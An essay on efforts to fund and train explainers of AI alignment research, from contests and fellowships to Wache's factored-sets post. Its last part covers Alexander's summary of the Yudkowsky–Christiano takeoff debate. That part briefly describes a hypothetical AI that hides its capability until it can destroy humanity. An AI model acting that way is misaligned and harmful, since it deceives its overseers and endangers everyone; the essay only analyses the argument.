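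The contest judges had little time for each entry. Besides Richardson's own 60 to 80 hours, other people spent about 70 hours on advertising, fundraising and scoring. If all 70 had gone into scoring, each of the 96 readings would have averaged less than 45 minutes. Jacob, the reader who offered $500 for a distillation of Wentworth's proof, gave up on judging one after two hours. The contest judges knew the field much better than he did, but 45 minutes is not long to compare an explanation with a difficult original and look for subtle errors.

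The choice of judges was a bigger weakness. Richardson wanted each explanation to suit readers a few levels below the original's audience, but asked alignment researchers to judge whether it did. A commenter on riceissa's critique of the call for distillers wrote that explainers who don't listen to experts produce something popular and misleading, while those who lose touch with beginners produce something that every expert praises and no beginner can follow. Expert judges are good at catching the first failure but bad at catching the second. Having a few first-year students read the finalists would have helped.

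### What the contest found

Richardson received 165 expressions of interest and, after removing revisions and accidental duplicates, 48 entries from 26 universities. Scott Alexander had advertised the contest on Astral Codex Ten, and Richardson had cited Alexander's posts as examples of great distillation. Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains a research programme of Wentworth's. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent tends to result from a process that keeps whatever performs well, such as evolution, a market or AI training. The result Kwa explained in his own distillation is closely related to these theorems.

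Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*. It explains a paper on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single faint patterns that make an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures they are added to. There were 15 other prizes, six of $500 and nine of $250. Callum McDougall of Cambridge won one of the $500 prizes. If the top two prizes were as advertised, the total was $9,000.

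That is about $530 for each winning explanation, plus eight or nine hours of the organisers' time. Distill's editors had spent up to 80 hours on coaching for a single article. The contest was a worse deal for the students. The prize money averaged $188 per entry, so if entries took as long as Kwa's 24 hours, the average pay was under $8 an hour, and most entrants got nothing. Students might well accept this for the practice and the line on a CV, but a working researcher probably would not.

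As a way of finding talent, the contest has some evidence in its favour. Richardson asked Wentworth for feedback, and the winner was judged to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Other people asked for the winners' details so that they could invite them to events. At Berkeley most of the entries came from students who had never had contact with the effective altruism group before, and one of these students won $500. A few of the newcomers later joined its reading groups or social events. Berkeley supplied only five of the 48 entries but won three of the eight largest prizes, so advertising on campus, mostly with flyers, seems to have reached some strong students. (Sitting behind a table with a banner during exam season did not work at all.)

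Richardson concluded that the contest could identify research talent to at least some degree. The evidence is one favourable opinion of the person who came top. Richardson reports no opinions of entrants who won nothing, which would be needed to show that the scores separated the promising students from the rest. It is also unclear how many of the winners would have gone into alignment anyway. Richardson knew that this mattered, and argued that about 140 hours of work would be worthwhile if it led even a few more people into the field.

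Richardson, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful, as did a couple of other readers. The students were writing for such newcomers, so their opinion carries some weight. But Richardson does not mention any researcher who understood or used an idea because of a contest entry, and nobody seems to have looked for one. The post announcing the results got 47 points and no comments on the EA Forum.

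The PDF format may have kept readers away. Richardson first asked for PDF files, but agreed to accept links after a LessWrong commenter objected that far fewer people would click through to a PDF than would read a post on the site, where they could also leave comments. An entry available only as a file on a university group's website would have had little chance of reaching anyone. By contrast, a summary of the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* report posted on LessWrong in June, with a link to the contest, earned 70 points, nearly three times as many as Kwa's distillation.

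### Prizes for reaching the public

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, also paid for explanations in 2022, but these were aimed at people outside the field. In April it announced $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. Twenty-nine volunteers screened more than 800 entries, the staff reviewed and fact-checked those that remained, and the Center published roughly the top tenth in a spreadsheet. The winners received unequal shares, averaging about $250 if there were 80 of them.

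The contest collected a lot of material cheaply, though not all of it was new, since many entrants took their arguments from existing work. When a reader asked for a ranking, one of the organisers said they didn't have enough data to rank the winners accurately, and that the best argument depends on the audience and the point someone is trying to make. The Berkeley judges could at least compare an entry with the text it was meant to explain.

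*$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* (Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang, 2022) announced the Center's second contest that August. The contest offered up to ten bounties of $2,000 for explainers that would make sense to somebody who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or visited LessWrong or the EA Forum. An explainer had to draw on several sources, and most would take less than half an hour to read or watch. Videos, podcasts and infographics were eligible. The organisers also accepted material that its creators had published elsewhere, if it was new since 4 August, and gave small prizes to people who pointed them to winning work.

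The organisers wanted broader surveys than the Berkeley students had written. When one commenter recommended summarising in bullet points the examples of good public writing in the announcement, an organiser replied that they did not just want distillations of single pieces of earlier work. Woodside and colleagues hoped that accessible writing would get more technologists and policymakers to take the dangers of AI seriously. That goal differs from reducing research debt. An explainer can convince a policymaker that a problem is real without giving a researcher anything to build on, and the number of people it persuaded would be a poor measure of its quality. The organisers did rule out anything they believed to be false or misleading, which protected against deception, the most obvious way to win people over.

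The money for the bounties initially came from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange set up in February 2022. On 11 November the exchange filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. The Center found another funder and kept paying bounties. One of the organisers promised to report the results in January, and a commenter later asked where to find the report.

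### The Blog Prize

The largest prizes were offered for blogs. *Effective Ideas is announcing a $100,000 blog prize* (Whitaker, 2022) announced up to five awards of $100,000 each for the best new blogs on themes related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Nick Whitaker judged the prize with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Fin Moorhouse. Two grant-makers, the FTX Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy, funded it.

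Whitaker complained that the movement was growing too slowly and did most of its thinking in internal discussions and private documents. He wanted writers who could take the ideas to a wider public. Blogs hosted only on LessWrong or the EA Forum did not qualify, because outsiders tend to see those sites as meant for members. Entrants got a guide to starting a blog, advice on writing and strategy, and a private chat group for commenting on one another's work. About half of a blog's posts needed to touch on the prize's themes. Whitaker suggested two long posts or four short ones a month, though he said one incredible post could also win.

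The prize was for blogging in general, not for explaining other people's research. One commenter asked whether a writer good at repackaging existing ideas could win, or whether all the winners would have original ideas. The published rules leave this unclear. Another commenter suggested giving bloggers access to the private documents to write up the main points, which would have been much closer to Wentworth's adjunct distiller role.

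Whitaker took the idea from Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. *Emergent Ventures prizes for best new and recent blogs* (2020) offered an initial $100,000, with up to five more awards possible, for blogs about liberty, prosperity and progress that were less than a year old or would start within six months. According to *Blog and Substack contest winners* (2020), Cowen had picked three winners by that November. They included Anton Howes, a historian of invention who had recently published a book, and *Works in Progress*, an online magazine that Whitaker had co-founded. These winners were already capable writers, so Cowen seems to have rewarded existing ability.

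Readers argued about the size of the awards. Whitaker calculated that if 100 people entered, the prize would be worth an average of $5,000 to each of them for a year of part-time work. Critics replied that only people with savings can risk a year on a small chance of $100,000, so the prize would miss talented writers who needed the money. One pointed to the programmer Drew DeVault, who had paid $20 to anyone who started a blog and another $20 if they wrote three more posts within six months. Several of the blogs were still active two and a half years later. Whitaker liked the idea and said he was also making small grants to promising writers. Another reader said the $100,000 prize had them seriously thinking about starting a blog, and doubted that $15,000 would have done so.

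Some people also worried that the money might lead entrants to hide their objections to effective altruism, because they expected the judges to dislike them. Whitaker said that criticism could win, and that he had already made grants to people with major criticisms of the movement. On LessWrong, one commenter asked why it should matter whether a good blog was connected to effective altruism, and said that if a rival movement was producing better blogs, funders should consider paying for those. The question applies to distillation prizes too, since someone who wants more readers for an idea will often choose different winners from someone who wants better explanations.

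It is unclear whether anyone won one of the five large awards. After the project's website went offline, a commenter on the announcement asked where to find the winners. The collapse of FTX may explain the lack of information, though Longview was also a funder.

### Whether money can buy good explanations

Prizes might get people to write more or better explanations than they otherwise would, or might reveal who can already write them. The best data on the first possibility come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the EA Forum and for several years gave regular prizes for its best posts. Staff compared how often winners posted in the six months before and after a prize. The control group was people who had written posts with more than 50 points but had never won. Winning made no difference to how often people posted. Few winners said the prize made them want to write more, even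 when staff asked them directly, and the Centre ended the prize.

Several readers thought that the Centre had measured the wrong thing, because the hope of a prize ought to affect people before they win and might improve their posts without making them post more often. One reader said that the prize had made them try harder, which made them less likely to post at all, and they considered this good for the site. Another had told the Centre that the prize did not motivate them, but now thought that this was false and that they had found it too arrogant to admit hoping to win. The control group was also not random. The study therefore does not show that a contest for explaining particular texts would fail. The Centre's creative writing contest seemed to attract much more interest than the regular prize.

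The Distillation Contest helped prompt riceissa's critique, which appeared while students were still working on their entries. Riceissa thought prizes were fine as a side project but could not be the main plan. The critique compares explaining things well to writing mathematical proofs. Bright high school students write terrible proofs, but a few university courses will reliably teach them to write decent ones. They also write terrible explanations, and no course reliably fixes that, so riceissa also favoured mentoring. A prize can persuade such a student to spend a weekend writing, but it cannot teach them to explain well.

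Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought money could still be useful if funders could recognise the few people who were already great at explaining. On this view, a contest is a way to find those people, and a larger one is more likely to succeed. Suppose one student in a hundred has the talent, and entrants are no better than average. The chance that 48 entries include at least one from such a student is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. With 800 entries it is almost certain. If one student in twenty has the talent, 48 entries give a 91% chance. The real odds were probably better, because students who like explaining things are more likely to enter.

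A search also needs a reliable way to recognise talent. Wentworth expected this to be easier than in most fields, because an explainer's work is public and even people with little expertise can judge it. Readers may think they have understood when they have not, so he proposed having them use what they learned. None of the contests included that step. The Berkeley judges already understood the subject, the Center's volunteers looked for persuasive arguments, and the Blog Prize judges looked for writers who could attract an audience.

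A commenter on the critique sketched a prize in which testers would assess a particular skill and reward the students who did best. Those students would then reward the explanations that had helped them most, so that money would go to explanations that worked. The commenter also noted that explainers might cheat by bribing the testers to set questions that favoured their own students.

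## Courses and projects that train explainers

While prizes pay for finished explanations, courses try to make writers better through practice and feedback on how readers responded. Several alignment projects took this second approach from the summer of 2022 onwards, but they differed over how soon people should start writing and what counts as distillation.

### The Distillation for Alignment Practicum

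Jonas Hallgren began working on a distillation course around the time of Wentworth's call. His co-lead was Callum McDougall, one of the $500 winners in the Berkeley contest. Wentworth told them to rebuild the course from scratch, and it became a practicum. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes it as closer to a study circle than a course. The trial run was due to start in the week of 16 September and last six weeks. The organisers wanted 9 to 20 participants in three to five groups of three or four, each with a facilitator. Applicants needed to have finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, or have equivalent knowledge.

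Hallgren and McDougall based the syllabus on the scientific method. In the first week, participants would form a theory of what makes a distillation useful. In the second, they would look for techniques by reading about how successful researchers write and studying some famous papers. The third week would cover how to understand difficult material. Participants would have a rough version of their own distillation by the end of week four and a full post by the end of week five. In the last week, they would compare the result with their original theory and discuss how to do distillation for a living.

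One applicant, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the announcement, thought the beginning was too theoretical. They suggested that everyone write a short distillation in the first week, get feedback and refine it, because this is probably the best way to improve. The applicant called this only an impression, but the timetable supports it, since each participant would go through that cycle only once. Someone who started with a mistaken idea of good writing might not find out until week four, with a week left to finish the post. The announced syllabus also had participants comment on each other's work, but it did not have them test it on outside readers.

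Another reader could not tell what the practicum was teaching. This reader understood distillation to mean presenting one existing work more clearly or concisely, which is roughly what the Berkeley contest had asked for. The draft curriculum had five categories with names like "Bushwhackers" and "Rosetta Scribes", and its suggested projects included mapping possible routes to human-level AI and translating interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) into chaos theory and back. If these counted, the reader said, the word was "hopelessly stretched" and meant little more than research that its author tries to write up clearly.

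Hallgren accepted the point and proposed a broader definition, under which a distillation reinterprets existing research. He defended the new names as a way of saying which sort of explaining somebody was doing. Bushwhacking, for example, meant cutting through a confusing post, and he asked for someone to do it for infra-Bayesianism. The names may be useful, but the broad definition makes the skill harder to teach, because a facilitator can check whether a reader now understands a text but has no comparable way to check whether a reinterpretation was worthwhile.

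There seems to be no public list of what the participants finished. One participant later described a second-week exercise, which was to study the writing in a classic paper by Claude Shannon, Alan Turing or Albert Einstein. The participant chose Einstein and learned little beyond obvious advice, such as putting one idea in each paragraph and defining the symbols in equations. They wondered whether textbooks, videos and casual writing were better models than scientific papers.

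Hallgren published an essay, *The Benefits of Distillation in Research*, six months after writing it, and said he had never been satisfied with it. It adds to Olah and Carter's account the idea that a stuck researcher can often borrow a framing from another part of the field, and that clear explanations make these framings quicker to find and try. Hallgren invented the essay's example, in which infra-Bayesians borrow a framing from work on eliciting latent knowledge, and he had little confidence in his graph of how much faster research would go.

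### Writing exercises at SERI MATS

SERI MATS was longer and better funded than the practicum. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) describes a plan for that summer in which scholars would read part-time for four weeks, try a two-week project with a mentor, and then spend eight weeks in Berkeley. Those who completed all three stages would receive $22,000 plus expenses. The organisers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the fastest way to learn, and that mentors' time was the scarcest resource.

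Wentworth was one of the mentors and used the programme to test his ideas about training. In *MATS Models*, he describes dividing his scholars into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" (distiller and facilitator). While the theorist tries to turn a vague intuition into mathematics, the distillitator asks for examples, repeats the idea back and tries to restate its core. The distillitator avoids adding new ideas, because a listener can easily replace a half-formed intuition with a different one, and later writes up the team's work. The role is similar to the adjunct distiller of the 2022 call, except that the team has a distillitator from the start and all its members are beginners.

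Wentworth thought that facilitating and distilling depend on the same skill, keeping one's mental picture in step with someone else's. Several of his exercises practise this. In one, a scholar reads a technical abstract from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to describe a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague, though Wentworth reports that nearly everyone complains too little. In another, scholars look for three examples of a concept, such as stable equilibrium, that are unlike any they have thought of before. Scholars also had editing sessions, where the only rule was to put a concrete example before every abstract statement, and workshops on writing a post's opening sentences.

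A participant named Rohan recorded the training stage of the following round, in late 2022, day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The third week was about writing. The group began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous way of moving the points of a disc within the disc leaves at least one point where it was. Rotating the disc, for example, leaves its centre in place. Each participant then chose a mathematical idea slightly beyond them, where they knew all the words but had not grasped the whole. They had to produce a draft by the third day and post it online before the next week.

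On the third day, participants swapped drafts, and each reader described the picture in their head as they read. The writer compared this with the picture they had meant to give. Rohan found this useful for spotting what he had not explained properly. Someone commenting on Wentworth's call had suggested a similar test, watching a reader think aloud. The exercise was an easier way to do this, though the reader was another trainee who expected to be confused.

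Rohan spent the week learning about his topic, transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and did not finish his piece. SERI MATS expected 10 to 20 hours of work a week at this stage, but Kwa had needed about 24 hours to explain one short proof, even with its author's help. Wentworth later agreed that many of the exercises needed more time. He also wrote that he had no idea how often people should repeat them or whether they build lasting skills. Participants told him they got a lot out of doing each one once, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their explanations improved.

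### AISafety.info

Rob Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, also started AISafety.info (or Stampy), a website of questions and answers about the dangers of AI. Volunteers built it over about three years. The site shows a few sample questions, and opening one brings up related questions beneath it. Visitors can also search by meaning and ask the editors questions the site does not answer. The aim was a single link that would suit almost anybody, from the curious to people who wanted to work in the field.

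Writers for the site take a question from a list, or suggest one, and draft an answer, usually a few paragraphs with links to fuller sources. Other writers comment on the draft in a shared document and on the chat service Discord. When the writer is confident in the answer, they ask reviewers to check it for publication. Readers who notice a mistake later can comment on the same document, as *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023) explains, so an answer can keep improving after it is published.

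The project began paying people in 2023, when *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five fellows $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. The donor group Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens provided the money. Applicants first had to write or improve answers, and the organisers would choose fellows partly for the quality of the feedback they gave one another. This tests a distiller better than a finished essay alone, because it also shows how they respond to a reader. A team member said the Center for AI Safety's contests had not inspired the scheme, and remarked that those contests had no clear outlet for the entries.

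*Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) offered a second fellowship at the same pay, from July to October, with at least five places. To recruit for it, the team held a three-day writing event in June with $2,200 in prizes. Stampy's instructions let participants use a language model to write the first draft if they marked it and took responsibility for any errors. People who had written nothing could still apply for the fellowship if they had helped others with their articles.

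In 2023, before the site's soft launch that October, one team member put its audience at about 20,000 visitors a month, while another called traffic "pretty low". Five fellows working full-time for three months put in roughly 2,400 hours. At 20,000 visitors a month, readers would save that much time within a year if each visitor saved 36 seconds. This estimate is too favorable to the project, since many visitors read very little and the volunteers who built the site deserve some of the credit. Still, paying people to write for an established audience seems to make more sense than paying them to write essays that few people will open.

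It was harder to cover everything that needed explaining. When brook, a volunteer on the site, asked EA Forum users which texts most needed distilling, someone else from the project listed whole subjects instead: the research plans of alignment organisations, AI policy, forecasts, and what the most powerful models could do. These subjects change every few months, whereas an explanation of a theorem can last for decades. The site therefore needs permanent editors, and a three-month fellowship pays for only some of the upkeep.

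In 2025, Topos Institute proposed a way to reduce the skill each author needs. Authors would publish diagrams and interactive widgets as separate pieces that others could cite and embed in their own articles. Someone applying a difficult method could then borrow a good explanation of it, so the few people with the skills to make these pieces could serve many authors. The proposal was a vision of how publishing might work, though, and someone would still have to make the pieces.

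Other programs train people to reach the public. Mox announced a paid, full-time, three-month fellowship for 20 AI safety communicators, who would work in person on YouTube videos, podcasts and short clips. The fellowship's models included Miles's channel and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast of long interviews. Mox claimed two hours of attention for each dollar spent, which it called remarkably efficient compared with most awareness campaigns. But hours of attention measure how long people watched, and a viewer can finish an entertaining video without being able to explain its argument.

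### Exposition as a science

These programmes all assumed that somebody knew what to teach. Riceissa argued in May 2022 that almost nobody did, then proposed ways to find out in a follow-up post, *Exposition as science*. These include picking a type of explanation and trying to make the best one ever, and looking for techniques that would improve one small part of any explanation.

Riceissa began a blog of solutions to Terence Tao's *Analysis I*, an undergraduate mathematics textbook, and got through about a third of the exercises. The blog gave several proofs where possible, explained how to think of the solution, and let readers ask questions under each exercise. Riceissa also paid for an independent review. None of this was difficult, and riceissa concluded that solutions manuals, the books of worked answers that accompany textbooks, are bad mostly because people don't try very hard to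 make them good.

The best worked-out technique concerns examples in mathematics. Riceissa sorts them into four types:

- obvious examples, which plainly fit the definition
- surprising examples, which fit it although they look as if they shouldn't
- obvious non-examples
- surprising non-examples, which look as if they fit but don't

In riceissa's experience, most textbooks give obvious examples and occasionally a surprising non-example. Good students find the rest themselves, and one could argue that this is their job. Riceissa would rather identify what good learners do and write it out for everyone else. This saves effort overall, because the writer has to find a surprising example only once. Wentworth's exercises train individuals to supply the missing examples, which helps them with every text they read but doesn't help other readers.

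Another technique is "discovery fiction", an invented but plausible story about how somebody could have come up with an idea. Riceissa also proposed that writers keep an explicit model of what the reader understands at each point, including likely misunderstandings and the limits of memory, and plan the text to take the reader from there to full understanding. Good writers already do this by instinct.

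Riceissa admitted that the list was disorganised, and most of its suggestions rest on riceissa's own judgement of what helps. A teacher could test the four types of example by giving one class a definition with obvious examples and another class the same definition with all four types, then asking both to classify new cases. The experiment would be easy to run, and it would also have given the practicum something definite to teach.

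### The wave in hindsight

A LessWrong user who later reviewed Wentworth's call thought a wave of distillation projects had followed it, although the field may have been ready for one anyway. The reviewer found some of the results great but many mediocre, and had come to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. People naturally write up a subject while learning it, and the reviewer had probably encouraged them to. This is good for the writer, but most learners are not yet skilled, so their posts made the good ones harder to find.

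The reviewer did not blame the call, which had asked for distillers and listed the skills they would need. The contests and the SERI MATS exercises mostly produced distillations, and writing one does not make someone a dedicated distiller. This fits the programmes' schedules. SERI MATS participants had one week for writing, and practicum participants had two or three, before they returned to training as researchers. Only AISafety.info paid people to explain things full-time for months, and its fellows mostly wrote short answers for newcomers rather than explanations of the theories that researchers such as Demski were struggling with.

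Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (2022), a successful explainer, came out of Wentworth's workshop in the same round that Rohan described. It explains a new mathematical treatment of cause and time that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, published in 2021. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* topic page lists her explanation with 189 points and a reading time of 12 minutes, and the original with 157 points and 24 minutes. By comparison, another scholar's distillation of Evan Hubinger's work, written for SERI MATS in July 2022, had 15 points.

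Wache starts with a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle. Colour and shape together "factor" this set because every combination of a colour and a shape matches exactly one item, much as 2 × 3 gives 6. She then shows sets where this fails. One has no orange star, so some combinations match nothing. In another, one of the supposed factors puts every item in the same group, which is like counting 1 as a factor of 6. She also asks whether a single property that gives each item its own group can factor a set, which it can. Her examples cover all four of riceissa's types, though she may not have had the list in mind.

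The "history" of a property is the set of factors you need to know to work it out. If items differ in colour, shape and fill, and a grouping depends only on colour and shape, those two factors are its history. One property comes before another in time if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller. Wache applies this to data about two bits, X and Y, and defines a third variable, Z, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

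| | Y is 0 | Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 1% (Z is 0) | 9% (Z is 1) |
| X is 1 | 81% (Z is 1) | 9% (Z is 0) |

*Wache's example: the probability of each pair of bits, with the value of Z in brackets.*

X and Y are related, since X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only 1 of every 82 cases where Y is 0. With the usual method of causal graphs, this alone is not enough to determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. But X and Z are unrelated, since Z is 0 in a tenth of cases whether X is 0 (1% out of 10%) or 1 (9% out of 90%). In Garrabrant's theory, unrelated properties must have histories that don't overlap, so X and Z can serve as the factors. Working out Y takes both factors, while working out X takes only X, so X comes before Y. Wache concludes that X causes Y.

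The LessWrong team member who featured the post praised its pictures, its clear links to causal graphs, its emphasis on which of Garrabrant's results matter most, and Wache's replies to comments. They also liked the exercises, which were simple enough to help readers remember the definitions without interrupting the reading. Wache hides each answer below blank space, so readers can check their understanding immediately. Wentworth had proposed guarding against false confidence by having people use what they learned, and Wache's exercises do this. Many learners' write-ups, by contrast, only record how the writer came to understand something.

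Her subject was also better than Kwa's, because the original was long and difficult and many people wanted to understand it. She thanked five people for feedback and discussions, including Garrabrant himself. The team member thought the pictures helped less towards the end, in the part about causes.

Readers also found problems in that part. One wrote a short program that chooses Y first and then chooses X with odds that depend on Y, and it produced exactly the probabilities in the table. Wache replied that this works only if the odds have exact values. In the program, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Y is 1. If X were 0 in 70% of those cases, Z would be 0 in 7.4% of cases when X is 0 and 6.3% when X is 1, so X and Z would no longer be unrelated. She ruled out this explanation because such an exact coincidence is very unlikely.

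Another commenter pointed out that the usual theorems against such coincidences make assumptions that may not hold when Z is constructed from X and Y. Wache agreed that the conditions of the theorem they cited did not apply here and said she wasn't completely sure. A different reader found a mistake in her argument against a hidden common cause. They noted that smoke and screams may both come from a house fire, but nobody can deduce from them for certain whether there is a fire. Wache corrected the post.

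Wache's explanation was therefore wrong in places, and its main conclusion is stronger than some readers would accept. But the whole example fits in a small table and anybody can redo the arithmetic, so readers could check her explanation, whereas Jacob could not check Kwa's. Another reader asked what the theory had gained if somebody still had to think of Z first. Wache answered that a formal procedure for finding causes with factored sets probably existed, but she did not know whether anyone had written it up.

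## How Astral Codex Ten explained alignment debates

Wache's readers could check her explanation by redoing the arithmetic in a small table. Many alignment disputes offer no similar check, because the participants argue in prose, from analogies and partly stated assumptions. Several people in the field named Scott Alexander as an example of someone who could explain this kind of material.

Aris Richardson offered entrants to the Berkeley contest two models: Holden Karnofsky, who had written a roadmap to his own long series of posts about AI, and Alexander, whom Richardson praised in *Calling for Student Submissions* for having distilled "multiple complex dialogues (and even a meme)". Earlier that month, a commenter under *Call For Distillers* had noted that Alexander's latest post on AI came out just after Wentworth's call. "My god is he good," the commenter wrote, and wondered what the implications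 were. Alexander replied that he planned to work through the MIRI dialogues, and asked people to tell him if something else would be a better use of his time.

Callum McDougall, who won one of the contest's $500 prizes, had discovered the MIRI conversations through the same post by Alexander. He found the post "incredibly clear and informative" and had been thinking of doing something similar for another conversation in the series when the contest prompted him to try.

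The original debates needed explaining. One reader of the debates about takeoff speed was too confused to state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another found the series long and difficult, and recommended a short exchange in the comments instead.

### How the takeoff post works

In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about how quickly AI would go from modest to transformative effects on the world. Paul Christiano expects a gradual acceleration, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something close to a jump. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had already covered Yudkowsky's disagreements with Richard Ngo about agents and with Ajeya Cotra about forecasting AI from biology.

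The debate Alexander summarised was disorganised, spread across an essay, chats and posts. Christiano (2018) had argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they make the real thing, so a slightly worse AI should transform the world before an extremely powerful one exists. Yudkowsky responded on 14 September 2021 in a chat that was later published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For more than four hours, he pasted in passages of the essay and replied to each one as he read it. More posts and chats followed, and Alexander tells his readers that he will summarise all this "as if it all happened at once".

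Because Alexander merged the material, he could reorder it. Yudkowsky discusses regulation under at least four of the essay's headings, with examples from vaccines, self-driving cars, house-building and translation. Alexander combines these remarks into one claim with one example: the government can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI that destroys the world won't wait for approval, so people might get no warning from economic growth.

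Alexander also uses a numerical example to explain Yudkowsky's argument about deception. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing will wait, while one that can hide everything will strike. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend for a year to be stupider than it is.

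Alexander calls both of these "contingent" disagreements. Even if Christiano is right that the underlying progress is smooth, regulation and deception could hide it until it was too late. Yudkowsky also has "fundamental" objections, in which he denies that the progress is smooth. This division, which the transcript lacks, helps a newcomer a lot because someone who rejects Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence can still accept his point about regulators.

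Alexander quotes each side's important claims and then restates them in plainer words. Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander adds that output currently doubles about every 25 years, and that Christiano thinks it "will go crazy slowly". Annual growth would rise from about 3% to 19% before it reached 100%.

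Before presenting Yudkowsky's side of the argument, Alexander explains why the speed of takeoff matters. In a slow takeoff, people would see the danger coming and could test weaker AIs and bring in governments, but nobody would control the outcome. In a fast one, researchers would have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built the first powerful AI would control what happened next. Alexander concludes that people who expect a slow takeoff should put less effort into perfecting technical details in advance and more into being able to steer governments and companies.

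The passage gives a general reader a reason to continue, and little in the transcript does the same. Yudkowsky responds there to the possibility of a few profitable years before the end by saying twice, in capitals, that everyone still dies. But Alexander makes the stakes sound more settled than they were. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an earlier critique of Christiano's position, pointed out that his "slow" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. It also predicted that even resolving the debate completely would change little about AI safety work. Alexander ends up near this position himself, advising readers to prepare for either scenario and worry about which is more likely only where there are real tradeoffs.

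Most of Alexander's jokes help explain the debate. People on LessWrong use "reference class tennis" for a debate in which each side keeps offering a different comparison. Alexander illustrates it with one side saying AI must be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other saying it must be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. He then lists comparisons that were really used, including the Industrial Revolution and chess engines by Christiano, and nuclear weapons and Bitcoin by Yudkowsky. The joke probably makes readers more suspicious of these serious comparisons.

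### Where Alexander got confused

Alexander also says when he doesn't understand something. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the two kinds of AI could have almost identical designs and still behave completely differently, as two similar nuclear reactions can. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, a thousand neutrons die out within 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times as large, they become about 22 million in the same number of generations.

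Alexander writes, "I got a bit confused." He can't see what would correspond to neutron decay in an AI, so it seems to him that any AI that can consistently improve its intelligence has already passed the threshold. He instead imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with an editable computer that has the same abilities, becoming immortal, and shutting himself away to tinker with it. The first improvement takes him a year. The next might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is slightly smarter.

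This is much easier to think about than a reactor, but it has the threshold Alexander thought was missing. If each improvement takes 90% as long as the one before, Musk can make any number of them within ten years, but if each takes 110% as long, he will make only seven in that time. Both rates are invented. A fairly small change in one number determines whether there is an explosion, which was Yudkowsky's point about neutrons.

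One commenter on McDougall's distillation got the same mathematics wrong, describing an AI whose intelligence goes from 10 to 11, then 11.1, then 11.11, as an example of 10% improvements that never explode. Another replied that 10% improvements would take the AI from 10 to 11, then 12.1, then 13.31, and so on. The first commenter admitted the mistake.

Alexander's case against Yudkowsky doesn't depend entirely on this point. He thinks that tools such as Codex, OpenAI's programming model, were already making AI research a little easier, and that the natural expectation is smooth progress from there. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to help a little, then a long gap in which better technology brings no further benefit, then superintelligence. Alexander asks for specific evidence of that gap. A threshold alone isn't evidence of one, because AI research could approach the threshold gradually,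 with people doing a shrinking share of the work over many years.

In the last part of the post, headed "And The Winner Is…", Alexander's answer is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He is reporting how the debate changed other people's opinions, not giving his own verdict. After the debate, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff would come true fell by about 4% to 69%, so most forecasters still sided with Christiano but had moved towards Yudkowsky. Alexander calls the results of a reader survey similar, but the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), so the respondents ended up on Yudkowsky's side.

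### From chimps to humans

Alexander, and then McDougall, took up one argument from the original exchange, and each changed it. Yudkowsky's premise is that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their impact on the world. A small change in brain design produced an enormous change in ability, so a small change in an AI might too.

Christiano's essay already contained a reply. Evolution was not selecting chimps for making tools, doing science or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have made them far better at these things went unused. Christiano argued that AI companies will be trying to build useful systems from the start, so they will make such simple changes as soon as they can, while their systems are still weak, and progress will look smooth. He later said in a podcast interview that reasoning appears much earlier if you optimise AI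 systems for it. Yudkowsky first commented publicly in 2018, saying he didn't find it intuitive that this answered the point about how fast our ancestors improved.

His long reply in 2021 has several steps:

- Evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either. Abilities that it selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough.
- Natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. If humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small addition to a chimp's brain must be able to provide them all. That is a fact about how intelligence can be built, and it holds whatever evolution was selecting for.
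- Selecting for generality should nonetheless change the curve. Systems like GPT-3 already had a wide but shallow kind of generality that no animal has.
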